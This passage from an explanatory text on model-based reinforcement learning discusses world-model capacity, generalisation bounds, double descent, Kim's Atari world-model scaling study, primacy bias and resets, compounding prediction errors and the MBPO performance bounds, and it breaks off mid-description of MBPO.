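Here H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half, and taking action 1 incurs a small penalty. The graph of each action's dynamics consists of two or three straight lines, so a tiny network can represent them.

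We can find the best policy by writing s in binary. Doubling shifts all the digits one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit. Action 1 also adds 1 in the H-th place. For example, if H = 4 and s = 0.10100 (0.625 in decimal), action 0 leads to 0.0100 and action 1 to 0.0101. The extra 1 reaches the first place three steps later, and the agent gets a reward. So the agent should take action 1 when the fifth digit of s is 0, and action 0 otherwise. As s goes from 0 to 1, the fifth digit alternates between 0 and 1, so the policy has 2⁵ = 32 pieces. In general it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. With γ = 0.99, H is 100 and the policy has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ pieces.

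Dong and colleagues proved that even a policy earning only 92% of the best possible return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, as does any Q function that leads to such a policy. A network with a fixed number of layers would therefore need exponentially many units. In their experiments on environments of this kind, DQN and several other algorithms, including some that practise in a learned model, did not reach the optimal reward even with plenty of samples. Planning directly in the model did solve the problem, because a planner doesn't have to store the policy.

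The construction is artificial because, with γ = 0.99, the agent would have to know the state to 101 binary digits. That is far more than any sensor provides, and a little noise would wipe out the digits that matter. But Dong and colleagues also generated simple dynamics at random and found complicated Q functions in a fair share of them. They also added a short planning stage to existing algorithms at test time, which improved scores on standard simulated robots, including a humanoid.

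This weakens the survey's argument. The second premise treats the need for capacity as a drawback of learning a model, but a model-free agent also needs a network, and in cases like these it needs a far larger one. Dong and colleagues note that the model can also be the one that needs the larger network. Part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict while having no effect on the reward. For example, if a walking robot is filmed in front of a busy street, a model of the whole image has to predict the traffic.

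### The same format, different complexity

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied complexity more directly, using language models as world models for text environments. Given the history of an episode and the agent's latest action, the model predicts the environment's text response. Three of the five environments follow fixed rules and cover household chores (ALFWorld), laboratory tasks (SciWorld) and a text adventure (TextWorld). The other two are open-ended. WebShop simulates a shopping site, and StableToolBench simulates the responses of a wide range of software tools.

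They trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the rule-governed environments the 1.5-billion-parameter model already captured the main dynamics, and larger models gained little. In the open-ended ones accuracy kept rising with size. The amount of data followed the same pattern, as the results for the largest model show:

| Environment | Exact next-state accuracy | Data after which accuracy levels off | Consistency over whole episodes |
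|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | about 20,000 episodes | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | about 20,000 episodes | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | about 20,000 episodes | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | about 70,000 episodes | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | still rising at 160,000 samples | single replies only |

Agents choose action sequences inside the world model, and these are then replayed in the real environment. The last column gives the success rate of the replays divided by the success rate of the same agents when they act in the real environment from the start. TextWorld's accuracy is low partly because the same state can have several correct descriptions and the test accepts only one.

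Size alone was not enough, even in the simple environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model in 2025, reached 77% on ALFWorld and 73% on SciWorld with three examples and no training on the transitions. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the environment's own data, got nearly everything right.

All five environments use text, so the form of the observations can't explain the differences between them. But the environments differ in more than openness. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the researchers gave the world model a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards. They couldn't do the same for WebShop, because its search results depend on a catalogue that the model never sees in full. When they started the simulation from real search results, consistency for one agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Much of WebShop's difficulty therefore came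 from missing facts, and a larger model probably helps partly by memorising more of them.

These models had also learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text before they saw any transitions, so the figure of 1.5 billion parameters doesn't indicate how large a network trained from scratch would need to be. The learned simulator of a four-legged robot that Singh audited has about 1.4 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many.

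### Building in what is already known

If more complex functions need more capacity, a designer can reduce the capacity needed by building part of the function into the model. For example, the force on a foot jumps when it lands, but the distance between the foot and the floor changes smoothly. In *ContactNets*, Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) have the network learn only smooth functions, which are these distances and the directions in which contact forces act. The jump comes from built-in physical rules that solid bodies push on each other only when they touch and can't overlap. After training on 60 seconds of real data, the model predicted realistic impacts and objects held in place by friction.

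Khader and colleagues kept the Gaussian process for robot arms. Their method sorts the data into modes, such as moving freely, sliding along a surface and being blocked, and fits a separate Gaussian process to each. A classifier predicts when the mode will change, and another Gaussian process predicts the sudden change in velocity that results. With little data, this clearly outperformed popular general-purpose models on a sliding block and an arm with seven joints. The method assumes that everything is rigid and that only the robot moves. If the arm pushes a loose box, what happens next depends on the position of the box as well as the positions and velocities of the joints, and the method has no variable for the box's position. A soft surface would also blur the sudden velocity changes that the method uses to separate the modes.

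Hamiltonian networks build in the conservation of energy. For a pendulum with angle q and momentum p, the network learns only one function, the total energy E(q, p). The motion then follows from two equations of classical mechanics:

rate of change of q = ∂E/∂p

rate of change of p = −∂E/∂q

Lagrangian networks are similar, but they use the difference between kinetic and potential energy and work with velocities, which are easier to measure than momenta. Both kinds of network can represent only motions that obey the laws of mechanics, a much smaller set than all possible functions. A basic Hamiltonian network can't represent friction. If a real pendulum loses 1% of its energy with each swing, it has 37% left after 100 swings, but the model predicts that it still has all of it. More data won't correct this, so the designer has to add a separate term for the losses. A walking robot needs another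 term for the energy that each footstep absorbs.

Sparse equation discovery looks for a short formula instead. The designer lists candidate terms, such as θ, θ², θ³, sin θ and the angular speed for a pendulum at angle θ. A regression then fits their coefficients, drops the smallest and repeats until only a few remain. For a pendulum with friction, two terms, sin θ and the angular speed, are enough, so a short recording may determine them.

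The difficulty is that the list of possible terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. For the walker's 23 inputs there are 300 terms with products of up to two variables, and 2,600 with up to three. For a 64-by-64 colour image there are about 75 million with up to two, so the method needs a compact state to start from. A missing term can also go unnoticed. If a pendulum model is fitted to small swings without sin θ on the list, the regression may settle on something close to θ − θ³/6. This is accurate to within 0.1% at 30 degrees, but at 180 degrees it gives about −2, where the correct value is 0.

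A language model can write the dynamics as a program. It reads a description of the environment and some recorded transitions, then writes a function that returns the next state. A computer runs the function on all the recorded transitions, and the language model revises the code wherever the output is wrong. For a maze, the program could be a few lines that move the agent one cell in the chosen direction unless there is a wall. That rule holds in mazes of any size, including ones the agent has never visited. The language model has billions of parameters, but its developers fitted them to text beforehand, so the agent only needs its samples to choose between candidate programs.

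Programs suit environments with clear rules and named state variables, but they handle friction and camera images much less well. When a program leaves out a variable that matters, such as whether the floor is wet, adjusting its constants can't fix the problem. Someone or something has to notice the pattern in the errors and add the variable.

A common compromise is to keep the physical equations or the program and train a network only on the difference between their predictions and the recorded data. The network can be small if the equations are nearly right, but if they are badly wrong, it has to learn most of the dynamics plus a correction for the mistakes.

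## How model size affects error when data are scarce

Built-in physics can keep a model small only when someone already knows the form of the dynamics. Otherwise the designer needs a flexible network, which, according to the 2020 survey's third premise, needs many samples to avoid overfitting. Standard statistics gives good reasons to expect this, but experiments with neural networks, including one that trained dynamics models of seven sizes on 26 Atari games, support the premise in some environments and contradict it in others.

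### Bias, variance and overfitting

Suppose we fit a model to 1,000 recorded transitions and measure its squared error on new transitions from the same environment. If we repeated this many times, with a different 1,000 transitions each time, the average error would split into three parts:

average error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness in the environment. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all the fitted models, and it is large for the walker's linear model. Variance is how much the fitted models differ only because they were fitted to different data.

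If ten measurements lie on a straight line apart from sensor noise, fitting a line to them requires estimating only two coefficients, so the noise largely cancels out. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients and passes through every point exactly, noise included, but it can swing far from the true line between the points. This is overfitting, where the error is zero on the training data but large on new data.

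In the textbook account, enlarging a model lowers its bias and raises its variance, so the error on new data follows a U shape as the model grows. The model size with the lowest error increases with the amount of data. On this account, a large network trained on few transitions is far above that size and has a high error because of its variance.

### Counting the candidates

Statisticians can turn this intuition into a guarantee by counting the networks that training could produce. A computer stores a network in a fixed number of bits, so there is only a finite number M of candidates. A prediction counts as wrong if it misses the true next state by more than some tolerance, and the n samples are assumed to be independent.

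1. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all transitions gets all n samples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn).
2. The probability that any such candidate gets all n samples right is therefore at most M × e^(−εn).
3. Setting this probability to a small number δ, such as 5%, and solving for ε gives the bound.

ε = (log M + log(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the samples has an error rate of at most ε. The logarithm is natural.

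For the walker's linear model, with 408 parameters of 32 bits each, log M is 408 × 32 × 0.693, about 9,050. With 100,000 samples, the size of the Atari 100k budget, the bound is about 9%. For a network with 6 million parameters, which is small by current standards, log M is 1.33 × 10⁸ and the bound is 1,330, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. To reach 9%, the agent would need about 1.5 billion samples, or roughly three years of nonstop Atari play. Real transitions are also not independent, since each frame of a game looks much like the one before.

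But the bound is only an upper limit. A value of 1,330 is compatible with a network that predicts perfectly or one that predicts nothing, so it can't show that large networks overfit on small datasets.

The bound is also needlessly pessimistic in treating all candidates alike. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses an old refinement in which each candidate h gets a probability P(h) before anyone looks at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

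true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

This version of the bound has a square root because it holds for networks that don't fit the data perfectly. If every candidate network gets the same probability, the bound again depends on the number of candidates, and the added term for the 6-million-parameter network is about 26. If networks that compress into a short file get higher probabilities, the bound depends on compressed size rather than the number of parameters.

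With 100,000 samples, the added term drops below 1 once the network is compressed to about 36 kilobytes. The uncompressed network is 24 megabytes, so it would have to shrink by a factor of nearly 700. At 1.25 kilobytes, the term would be about 0.19. Compression this strong may be possible, since Wilson reports that bounds of this family give useful guarantees for models with millions or even billions of parameters.

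Wilson argues more broadly that a model can be very flexible as long as training favours simple solutions. He fitted polynomials to datasets of many sizes from three problems of different complexity. In every case, a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the power of each term did at least as well as both a second-degree polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-degree one. The penalty kept the higher terms near zero on simple data, but the model could still use them to fit complicated data. With such a penalty, a designer doesn't have to shrink the model to suit a small dataset.

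### Double descent in a linear model

As a neural network grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, which is another departure from the U shape. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit its training data exactly. This pattern has been called double descent since 2019, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) describes the same curves in much older work on linear classifiers.

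Ordinary least squares is enough to produce it. Let the output be a weighted sum of p inputs plus noise of variance 1. Each input is an independent draw from a standard bell curve, and the squares of the true weights add up to 1, so half of the variation in the output is predictable. There are n = 100 records. If p is larger than 100, infinitely many sets of weights fit the records exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error for problems of this kind. Leaving out the noise, which no method can predict, the error is

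- for p up to 98: p/(n − p − 1), all of it variance
- for p from 102 upwards: n/(p − n − 1) of variance, plus 1 − n/p of squared bias

Between these ranges the expected error is infinite.

| Number of weights p | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20/79 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 90/9 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 200 | 100/99 = 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 100/899 = 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

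The peak arises because a model with about as many weights as records has essentially one way to fit them, even if that requires extreme weights. Suppose there is a single record, with an input of 0.01 and an output of 1 that is pure noise. A model with one weight fits this record only if the weight is 100, so it predicts 100 for an input of 1. If the model has a second input, equal to 1 in that record, the smallest weights that fit are about 0.01 and 1, and its predictions for ordinary inputs are around 1.

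Past the threshold, the bias has a different cause. A hundred records constrain only 100 directions in the space of the p weights, and the method leaves the components in the other directions at zero. With 1,000 weights, it therefore recovers on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true weight vector.

In this example, the error in the second descent never falls as low as the small model's error. With 1,000 weights it is four times the error with 20, and slightly above 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. No number of weights above the threshold would bring the error below 1, because 100/(p − 101) is always larger than 100/p.

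The effect of model size depends on the amount of noise and on what the designer knows. In the table, the true problem changes with p, since each row spreads the same total weight over a different number of inputs. Belkin and colleagues also studied a fixed problem with 100 inputs, of which the model uses a random p. With 40 records and a noise variance of 1/25, the error is 1 with no inputs, about 1.7 with 20, and about 0.63 with all 100, so the largest model has the lowest error. If the designer can add inputs in order of importance, the best model again has no more inputs than records.

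### Double descent in neural networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in a range of deep learning tasks. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of samples it can fit with almost no training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of samples available. Effective model complexity depends on the data and the length of training as well as the size of the network, so a network of fixed size can pass through the peak by training for longer.

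Double descent depends on how the network is trained. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* notes that it appears in networks trained without early stopping (halting when the error on held-out data stops improving) or regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage extreme solutions). Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that the usual forms of regularisation remove it, and point out that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language and image models improve with size. In linear regression, the best penalty on the weights provably removes the peak in error.

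Researchers also dispute whether a network with more parameters is really a more complex model. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured the complexity of a trained network's predictions separately on training data and on new images. Past the threshold, larger networks' predictions on new images were not necessarily more complex, so error that falls as parameters are added need not contradict the textbook U-shaped curve. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) reports that in one well-known experiment on handwritten digits, the second descent began exactly where the researchers had switched to a different way of setting the initial weights. But the second descent still appeared in an experiment on colour photographs that used the same initialization scheme throughout.

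The third premise therefore remains open for dynamics models. Size alone doesn't determine whether a network overfits, and the theory can't predict how accurate a particular network will be after training on a particular set of 100,000 transitions, so researchers have to train the networks and measure their error.

### Seven sizes of network on 26 games

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, studied the effect of model size using the games and data budget of Atari 100k. Earlier world models for Atari differ in design as well as size, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of size. Kim used a plain design so that little besides size would vary.

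An image encoder compresses each 64-by-64 frame into 512 numbers. A transformer reads up to 144 past steps of compressed frames, actions and rewards, and predicts the next compressed frame and reward. Kim kept the transformer's width fixed and varied its depth across 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 and 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million parameters. Each network trained on 100,000 transitions from one game, which gave it between 60 and 3,000 parameters per transition. Kim measured validation loss, the error on data kept out of training, and averaged it over eight runs.

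The games fell into four groups:

| Effect of a larger network | Games | Which games |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 6 | Alien, Amidar, Breakout, Gopher, Kangaroo, MsPacman |
| Worse, then better | 2 | Pong, Qbert |
| Better | 12 | Assault, Asterix, Boxing, ChopperCommand, CrazyClimber, DemonAttack, Hero, Jamesbond, Krull, PrivateEye, RoadRunner, UpNDown |
| No difference | 6 | BankHeist, Battlezone, Freeway, Frostbite, KungFuMaster, Seaquest |

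In Amidar, where the player paints a grid while enemies patrol it, networks with 8 to 12 layers predicted best, and the error rose steadily from 24 layers to 96. In Pong, the error fell up to 8 layers, rose from 12 to 48, and fell below its previous minimum at 96. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, networks with 4 layers predicted as well as those with 96.

Kim suggests that the deciding factor is how hard the next frame is to predict, which can differ a lot from how hard the game is to play. The cars in Freeway move at constant speed, so predicting them takes little more than adding a fixed number to each position. In Alien, Amidar and MsPacman, the model has to account for maze walls and several enemies that move independently. Breakout is harder to predict than it looks, because a tiny error in the ball's angle grows with every bounce. Kim proposed these explanations after seeing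 the results and didn't test them by measuring complexity in advance.

Averaged over all 26 games, the error fell with depth up to 48 layers. The network with thousands of parameters per transition predicted best in 12 games. The third premise implies that the largest networks should do badly with so few samples, but they did so in only six games.

### From better predictions to better play

A lower validation loss is useful only if it leads to better policies. Kim trained policies with PPO entirely inside the learned models, then ran them in the real games. All models of a given game used the same separate reward predictor, so differences in play could come only from the predicted frames.

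Kim scored the policies on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert that supplied the data. With the best network size for each game, the median score was 0.770 and the mean 0.749. The policies beat the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest. Scores tended to be higher in games where the reward predictor was more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.41), so reward prediction errors probably lowered scores in some of the other games.

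Kim also compared a good and a poor choice of size in four games, with 16 runs each. In Amidar and Qbert, policies from 12-layer models clearly outscored those from deeper models. In DemonAttack, a 48-layer model gave better policies than a 24-layer one, and in KungFuMaster the size made no difference. The comparison covers only four games, but validation loss identified the right size in all of them. Trying several sizes takes computing time but no additional real steps, so an agent could in principle do it for each new environment.

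### What the expert data leave out

The 100,000 transitions came from policies that Kim had first trained with PPO in the real games, for up to about 100 million steps each, so they include late stages of games that a beginner would never reach. Collection began with mostly random actions and shifted towards the expert's. The probability of a random action at step i was 1 − log₁₀(1 + i)/5, which is 40% at step 1,000, 20% at step 10,000 and almost zero at the end, and averages about 9% over the whole dataset.

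An agent that has to learn a game within 100,000 steps has no expert recording to learn from, and SimPLe had to start from random play. The score of 0.770 therefore shows how much of an expert's skill a model can preserve from a short recording of that expert. It isn't a result on the Atari 100k benchmark or a measure of the sample complexity of learning to play. Whether larger networks help agents that collect their own data is a separate question, though work on Dreamer, a family of such agents, has also reported gains from larger models.

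The image encoder is another reason for caution. Kim trained one encoder on frames from all 26 games, so even a model of one game relied on a component that had learned from the others. The study therefore tests the size of the prediction network when the shared encoder has already partly solved the problem of learning to read images from 100,000 frames.

There is also a problem with Kim's explanation of why larger networks did worse in six games. Kim calls this the classical regime and argues that the games are too complex for even a 96-layer network to reach the interpolation threshold, where a network can just fit its training data, so all the networks remain on the ordinary U-shaped curve. But in Amidar the training loss was practically zero for every network with four or more layers, so those networks had already reached the threshold. Kim uses near-zero training loss as the sign of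 reaching it elsewhere in the study.

In Amidar, larger networks fitted the training data as well as smaller ones but predicted new data worse, which is ordinary overfitting. That observation holds without the explanation, but there is no longer support for the suggestion that error would fall again with a still larger network, as it did in Pong. Double descent appeared in only two of 26 games, which is about what one would expect because Kim used early stopping and a penalty on the weights, which usually suppress it.

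### One model for all 26 games

Kim then trained single networks on all the games at once, with 2.6 million transitions in total. The two smallest could not fit the data closely, but the three larger ones could. Among these three, the error in every game fell or stayed level as the network grew, up to about 1.2 billion parameters. This included Amidar, Alien and Pong, where large networks had done worse in the separate experiments.

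However, a 24-layer network trained on a single game was more accurate than a shared network of the same size in all four games Kim tested. A shared network has to divide its parameters among 26 games. Joint training therefore made it safer to enlarge the model but did not make the model more accurate for its size.

Kim attributes the stability to the variety of the games, which acts as a form of regularisation. The simpler explanation is that the shared network had 26 times as much data. To separate the two, Kim ran a small test with the total held at 100,000 frames:

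- With Amidar alone, the error rose sharply between 12 and 24 layers.
- With half Amidar and half Assault, a game that rewards larger networks, the error on Amidar kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96.
- With half Amidar and half Gopher, another game that punishes larger networks, the rise came only slightly later than with Amidar alone.

In the mixed runs the network had only half as many Amidar frames, so overfitting should normally have begun at a smaller network size. Variety therefore seems to help by itself, at least when the other game is the right one. Two pairs of games and four runs per size are thin evidence, and Kim describes the test as preliminary. The test also addresses only the size at which overfitting begins, not whether splitting the data budget between games improves predictions of Amidar.

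### When the data arrive a little at a time

Kim's dataset was fixed before training started. When an agent collects its own data as it learns, the number of training updates for each new step of data also matters. Too few updates waste the data, while too many fit the current data too closely, as enlarging the network can.

In *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio*, Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard (2023) varied how often they updated DreamerV2, an agent that trains inside a world model of compressed latent states. Its default on Atari is one update for every 16 real steps. With a budget of 100,000 steps, scores improved as they raised the frequency to one update every two steps, then fell at one update per step. The default therefore made too little use of the data, and training could increase eightfold before overfitting outweighed the gain.

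Their method adjusts the training frequency automatically. It keeps a small share of the agent's experience out of training, though these steps still count towards the interaction budget, and checks the model's error on it every 500 steps. If the error has fallen since the last check, the method multiplies the training frequency by 1.3, and if the error has risen, it divides the frequency by 1.3. On Atari 100k, this settled at an average of one update every four steps and raised the mean score of the middle half of runs by roughly 300% over the default. It roughly matched the best fixed settings, one update every two or four steps, which would normally take several complete training runs to find.

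Dorka and colleagues point out that a smaller network can also reduce overfitting, but may perform worse than a larger one with the right amount of training. An agent with little data can therefore adjust how much it trains its model instead of shrinking it. In five Atari games run for 40 million frames, their method averaged one update every 13.5 steps, close to the default. The best amount of training per step evidently depends on how much data there is, and a setting tuned on long runs can be badly wrong for short ones.

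### Networks that stay with their early data

Training hard on a growing dataset also tends to make deep reinforcement learning agents overfit their earliest experience and then make poor use of what they collect later. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) identified this problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They periodically reset part of the agent's network to random values while keeping all the recorded experience, so that the new part learned from the whole dataset at once. This consistently improved scores on Atari 100k and the DeepMind Control Suite.

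That study dealt with model-free agents. In a model-based agent, the bias can affect both the policy and the world model. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, looked for it in both parts of Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). MBPO trains seven networks to predict the dynamics, uses them to generate short rollouts from recorded states, and trains a policy on those rollouts with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method.

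One experiment varied policy training and world-model training separately on a simulated one-legged hopper. The policy's scores rose with the number of updates per real step and declined only at about 80, whereas the scores of SAC without a model already declined at 20. The world model was much more sensitive to extra training. Training it twice as often as the default of once every 250 steps made little difference, but training it five or ten times as often lowered the scores considerably.

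Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the supply of data. The policy trains on a large and constantly changing set of generated transitions, which is hard to overfit, while the world model trains only on real ones. Consistent with this, they found that resetting the policy and value networks made MBPO worse, although it had improved SAC.

They also tested whether the agent's later data were too poor to learn from. They took the policy from a run that had failed because of too much model training, used it to collect the starting data for a new run, and trained the new model just as heavily. The new run learned faster, reached higher scores and had a more accurate model. This suggests that the failed agent had collected usable data that its model couldn't learn from, but doesn't prove it, because the new run also started with better data than the usual random play provides.

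### Resetting the world model

Qiao and colleagues then reset the world model instead of the policy, giving random values to the last two of the four hidden layers in all seven networks every 20,000 steps. With the model training ten times as often as normal, this clearly improved performance on three of four simulated robots. The fourth, the half-cheetah, had shown no sign of the bias. Late in training, the model's error fell both on the agent's current data and on data from a separately trained, nearly optimal SAC policy. The second drop suggests that the model had become more useful for reaching good behaviour.

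Resetting produced smaller gains with DreamerV2. On 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the typical score rose from 762 to 783 out of 1,000, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. These figures use the best training frequency for each version, but the improvement was larger at a fixed high frequency. With MBPO, the improvement shrank as the ensemble grew. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that resetting helps when the bias is strong, mostly when the model trains very heavily, and adds little for an agent with a well-chosen training frequency.

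Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found in *Stealing That Free Lunch* that MBPO failed to improve on a random policy in six of 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks. They tried resetting the entire predictive model every 20,000 steps, and at longer intervals up to 128,000, but the learning curves were indistinguishable from those without resets.

The model's error explains why. They measured it as a percentage of the size of the true value. In six tasks from the older Gym suite, the error settled well below 25%. In the six failing tasks it stayed above 25%, and in the hopping tasks above 100%, even on the transitions in the agent's own dataset. A model that predicts its own training data this badly is underfitting, so resetting it removes nothing harmful. In two of the tasks they also tried different hidden layer sizes, learning rates and amounts of training. Some of these changes reduced the model's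 error, but none improved the policy.

Resetting the policy and value networks helped in this suite. MBPO overtook ordinary SAC on both four-legged tasks and began to learn on one humanoid task. This is the opposite of Qiao and colleagues' result on the hopper, so which part of an agent needs resetting seems to vary with the task. When both algorithms used these resets, SAC still did better than MBPO.

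The cause of plasticity loss, in which networks lose the ability to learn, is still unsettled, according to *AltNet* (2025). The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the loss is concentrated in the later layers, which fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that resetting only the last layers works best. In an experiment with four updates per step, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the loss was most severe very early in training, and worse when the observations were noisy. The network lost less of its ability after each reset than after the previous one, so an agent might do best to reset often at the start and rarely later.

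Sometimes the error comes from outdated data rather than the network. If a robot picks up a heavy load or one of its joints stiffens, its old recordings no longer match its dynamics. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) detects such a change from a sudden jump in the world model's prediction error. The agent then discards most of its old transitions but keeps the trained network and lets it adapt. This worked better than starting again with a new dynamics model.

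## How prediction errors mislead planning

Kim measured overfitting in the usual way, as error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This captures all the harm overfitting does in a network that labels photographs, because one wrong label doesn't affect the next photograph. Overfitting does more harm in a dynamics model. Each prediction becomes the input to the next one, so errors compound over a rollout. The policy also keeps changing, which takes it to states that the data don't cover. Planning then picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes, including actions that seem good only because the model is wrong.

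### How errors compound

Suppose a model's prediction for a single step is always within ε of the truth. After one step a rollout is off by at most ε. The second prediction then starts from a slightly wrong state, so it carries the first error forward and adds a new one. If the real dynamics can multiply the distance between two states by at most L per step (L is called the Lipschitz constant), the error after H steps is at most

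ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε × (Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the subject, gives the same rate of growth. With a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the limits are:

| System | L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences shrink, as for a marble settling in a bowl | 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| Differences persist | 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
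| Differences grow, as for a pole balanced upright | 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m |

Fifty steps are less than half a second for the simulated walker. Halving the one-step error halves every number in the table, but when L is 1.1, the error grows back to its previous size in only about seven more steps. A better model therefore helps much less in an unstable system than in a stable one. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) varied the system, the data and the model, using both simulated and real recordings, and found that the system's dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error.

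The formula also assumes that the one-step error stays below ε at every state in the rollout. This assumption fails when the rollout drifts away from the recorded states, and the error can then grow faster than the table shows.

### States the data do not cover

An agent trains its new policy in the old model before collecting data on the states that policy visits. Even after it collects that data, most of its stored data comes from earlier policies.

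*Live in the Moment* (2022) tested adapting a dynamics model to the current policy as the policy changed. Every 1,000 real steps, the researchers drew 1,000 transitions from the current policy and compared the adapted model's error on them with an ordinary model's. The adapted model was much more accurate on simulated hopper, half-cheetah and walker robots, and on the hopper its errors also compounded less over long rollouts.

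Planning adds a bias because it favors plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 candidate plans are all really worth 10, and the model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 13.2, compared with about 11.5 if there were only ten candidates. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors. This is called model exploitation, and it is worse in practice than in this example because the model's errors tend to be largest where data is scarce.

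### A penalty larger than any possible return

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a limit on how far the return in a model can exceed the real return:

real return ≥ return in the model − C

C = 2γ × r_max × (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 × r_max × ε_π/(1 − γ)

- γ is the discount factor, and r_max is the largest possible reward in one step.
- ε_m is the model error, the distance between the model's distribution over next states and rewards and the true distribution. It is an average over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the time step where this average is largest.
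- ε_π is the policy shift, the distance between the new policy's choice of actions and the old policy's, in the state where they differ most.

Both distances are total variation distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A model error of 0.01 means roughly that the model is wrong about one outcome in 100.

If the policy improves by more than C in the model, it must also improve in reality. Now take γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01, no policy shift and rewards between 0 and 1:

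C = 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.01² = 198

No return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee is uninformative. A policy shift of 0.01 would add another 400 to the penalty. Even without a shift, keeping the penalty to 10 would require a model error of at most about 0.0005, or one wrong outcome in 2,000.

The penalty is so large because the proof assumes that errors accumulate at every step and that each one can spoil all the reward that follows, which is why 1 − γ is squared. The proof's shortcuts account for some of the excess. If the model error is at most 0.01 in every state, the imagined and real runs can still agree at step t with probability at least 0.99ᵗ, which limits the loss to about 50, though this is still half of the largest possible return.

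Total variation distance also doesn't depend on how close a wrong prediction is to the true next state. *Walker2D* is deterministic, so a model that always misses the next state by a thousandth of a millimetre has an error of 1, the maximum. The bound is therefore the same for a nearly perfect model of the walker as for a useless one.

### When using the model pays

Janner and colleagues then considered branched rollouts, which start from a state that the agent really visited and run for only k steps in the model. Their bound for this scheme simplifies to a penalty of

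2 × r_max × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

The first term is the penalty for starting from states that the old policy visited, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer, while the last term is the penalty for relying on the model, and it grows. Lengthening the rollout by one step reduces the first term by at most ε_π/(1 − γ) but increases the last by at least 2ε_π/(1 − γ). The total penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all, even if the model is perfect on the data it was trained on.

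The problem is the 2ε_π in the last term, which comes from assuming the worst about the model's accuracy wherever the new policy departs from the old one. To test this assumption, Janner and colleagues trained models on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the models and measured their error on each new version. The error rose as the policy moved away, but more slowly for models trained on more data. Extra data therefore made the models more accurate both on the states they had seen and on nearby ones.

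If the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′, is known, the penalty becomes

2 × r_max × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ)]

Extending a k-step model rollout by one step now improves the guarantee as long as the discounted policy shift γᵏε_π is larger than the model error ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.01, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.005 and 11 steps for an error of 0.009. If the error is 0.01 or more, it is best not to use the model at all. The guarantee is still empty, since the penalty at 69 steps is about 169. The formula is useful mainly for showing how the best rollout length depends on the model's accuracy away from its training data.

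### Model-Based Policy Optimization

The algorithm that Janner and colleagues built on this idea is MBPO, whose model Qiao and colleagues later tested for overfitting to early data. It works as follows:

1. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
2. At regular intervals, retrain an ensemble of seven networks on all stored transitions to predict the next state and the reward.
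3. For each real step, pick 400 stored states at random. From each, run the current policy for k steps in the model, choosing one of the seven networks at random for every prediction.
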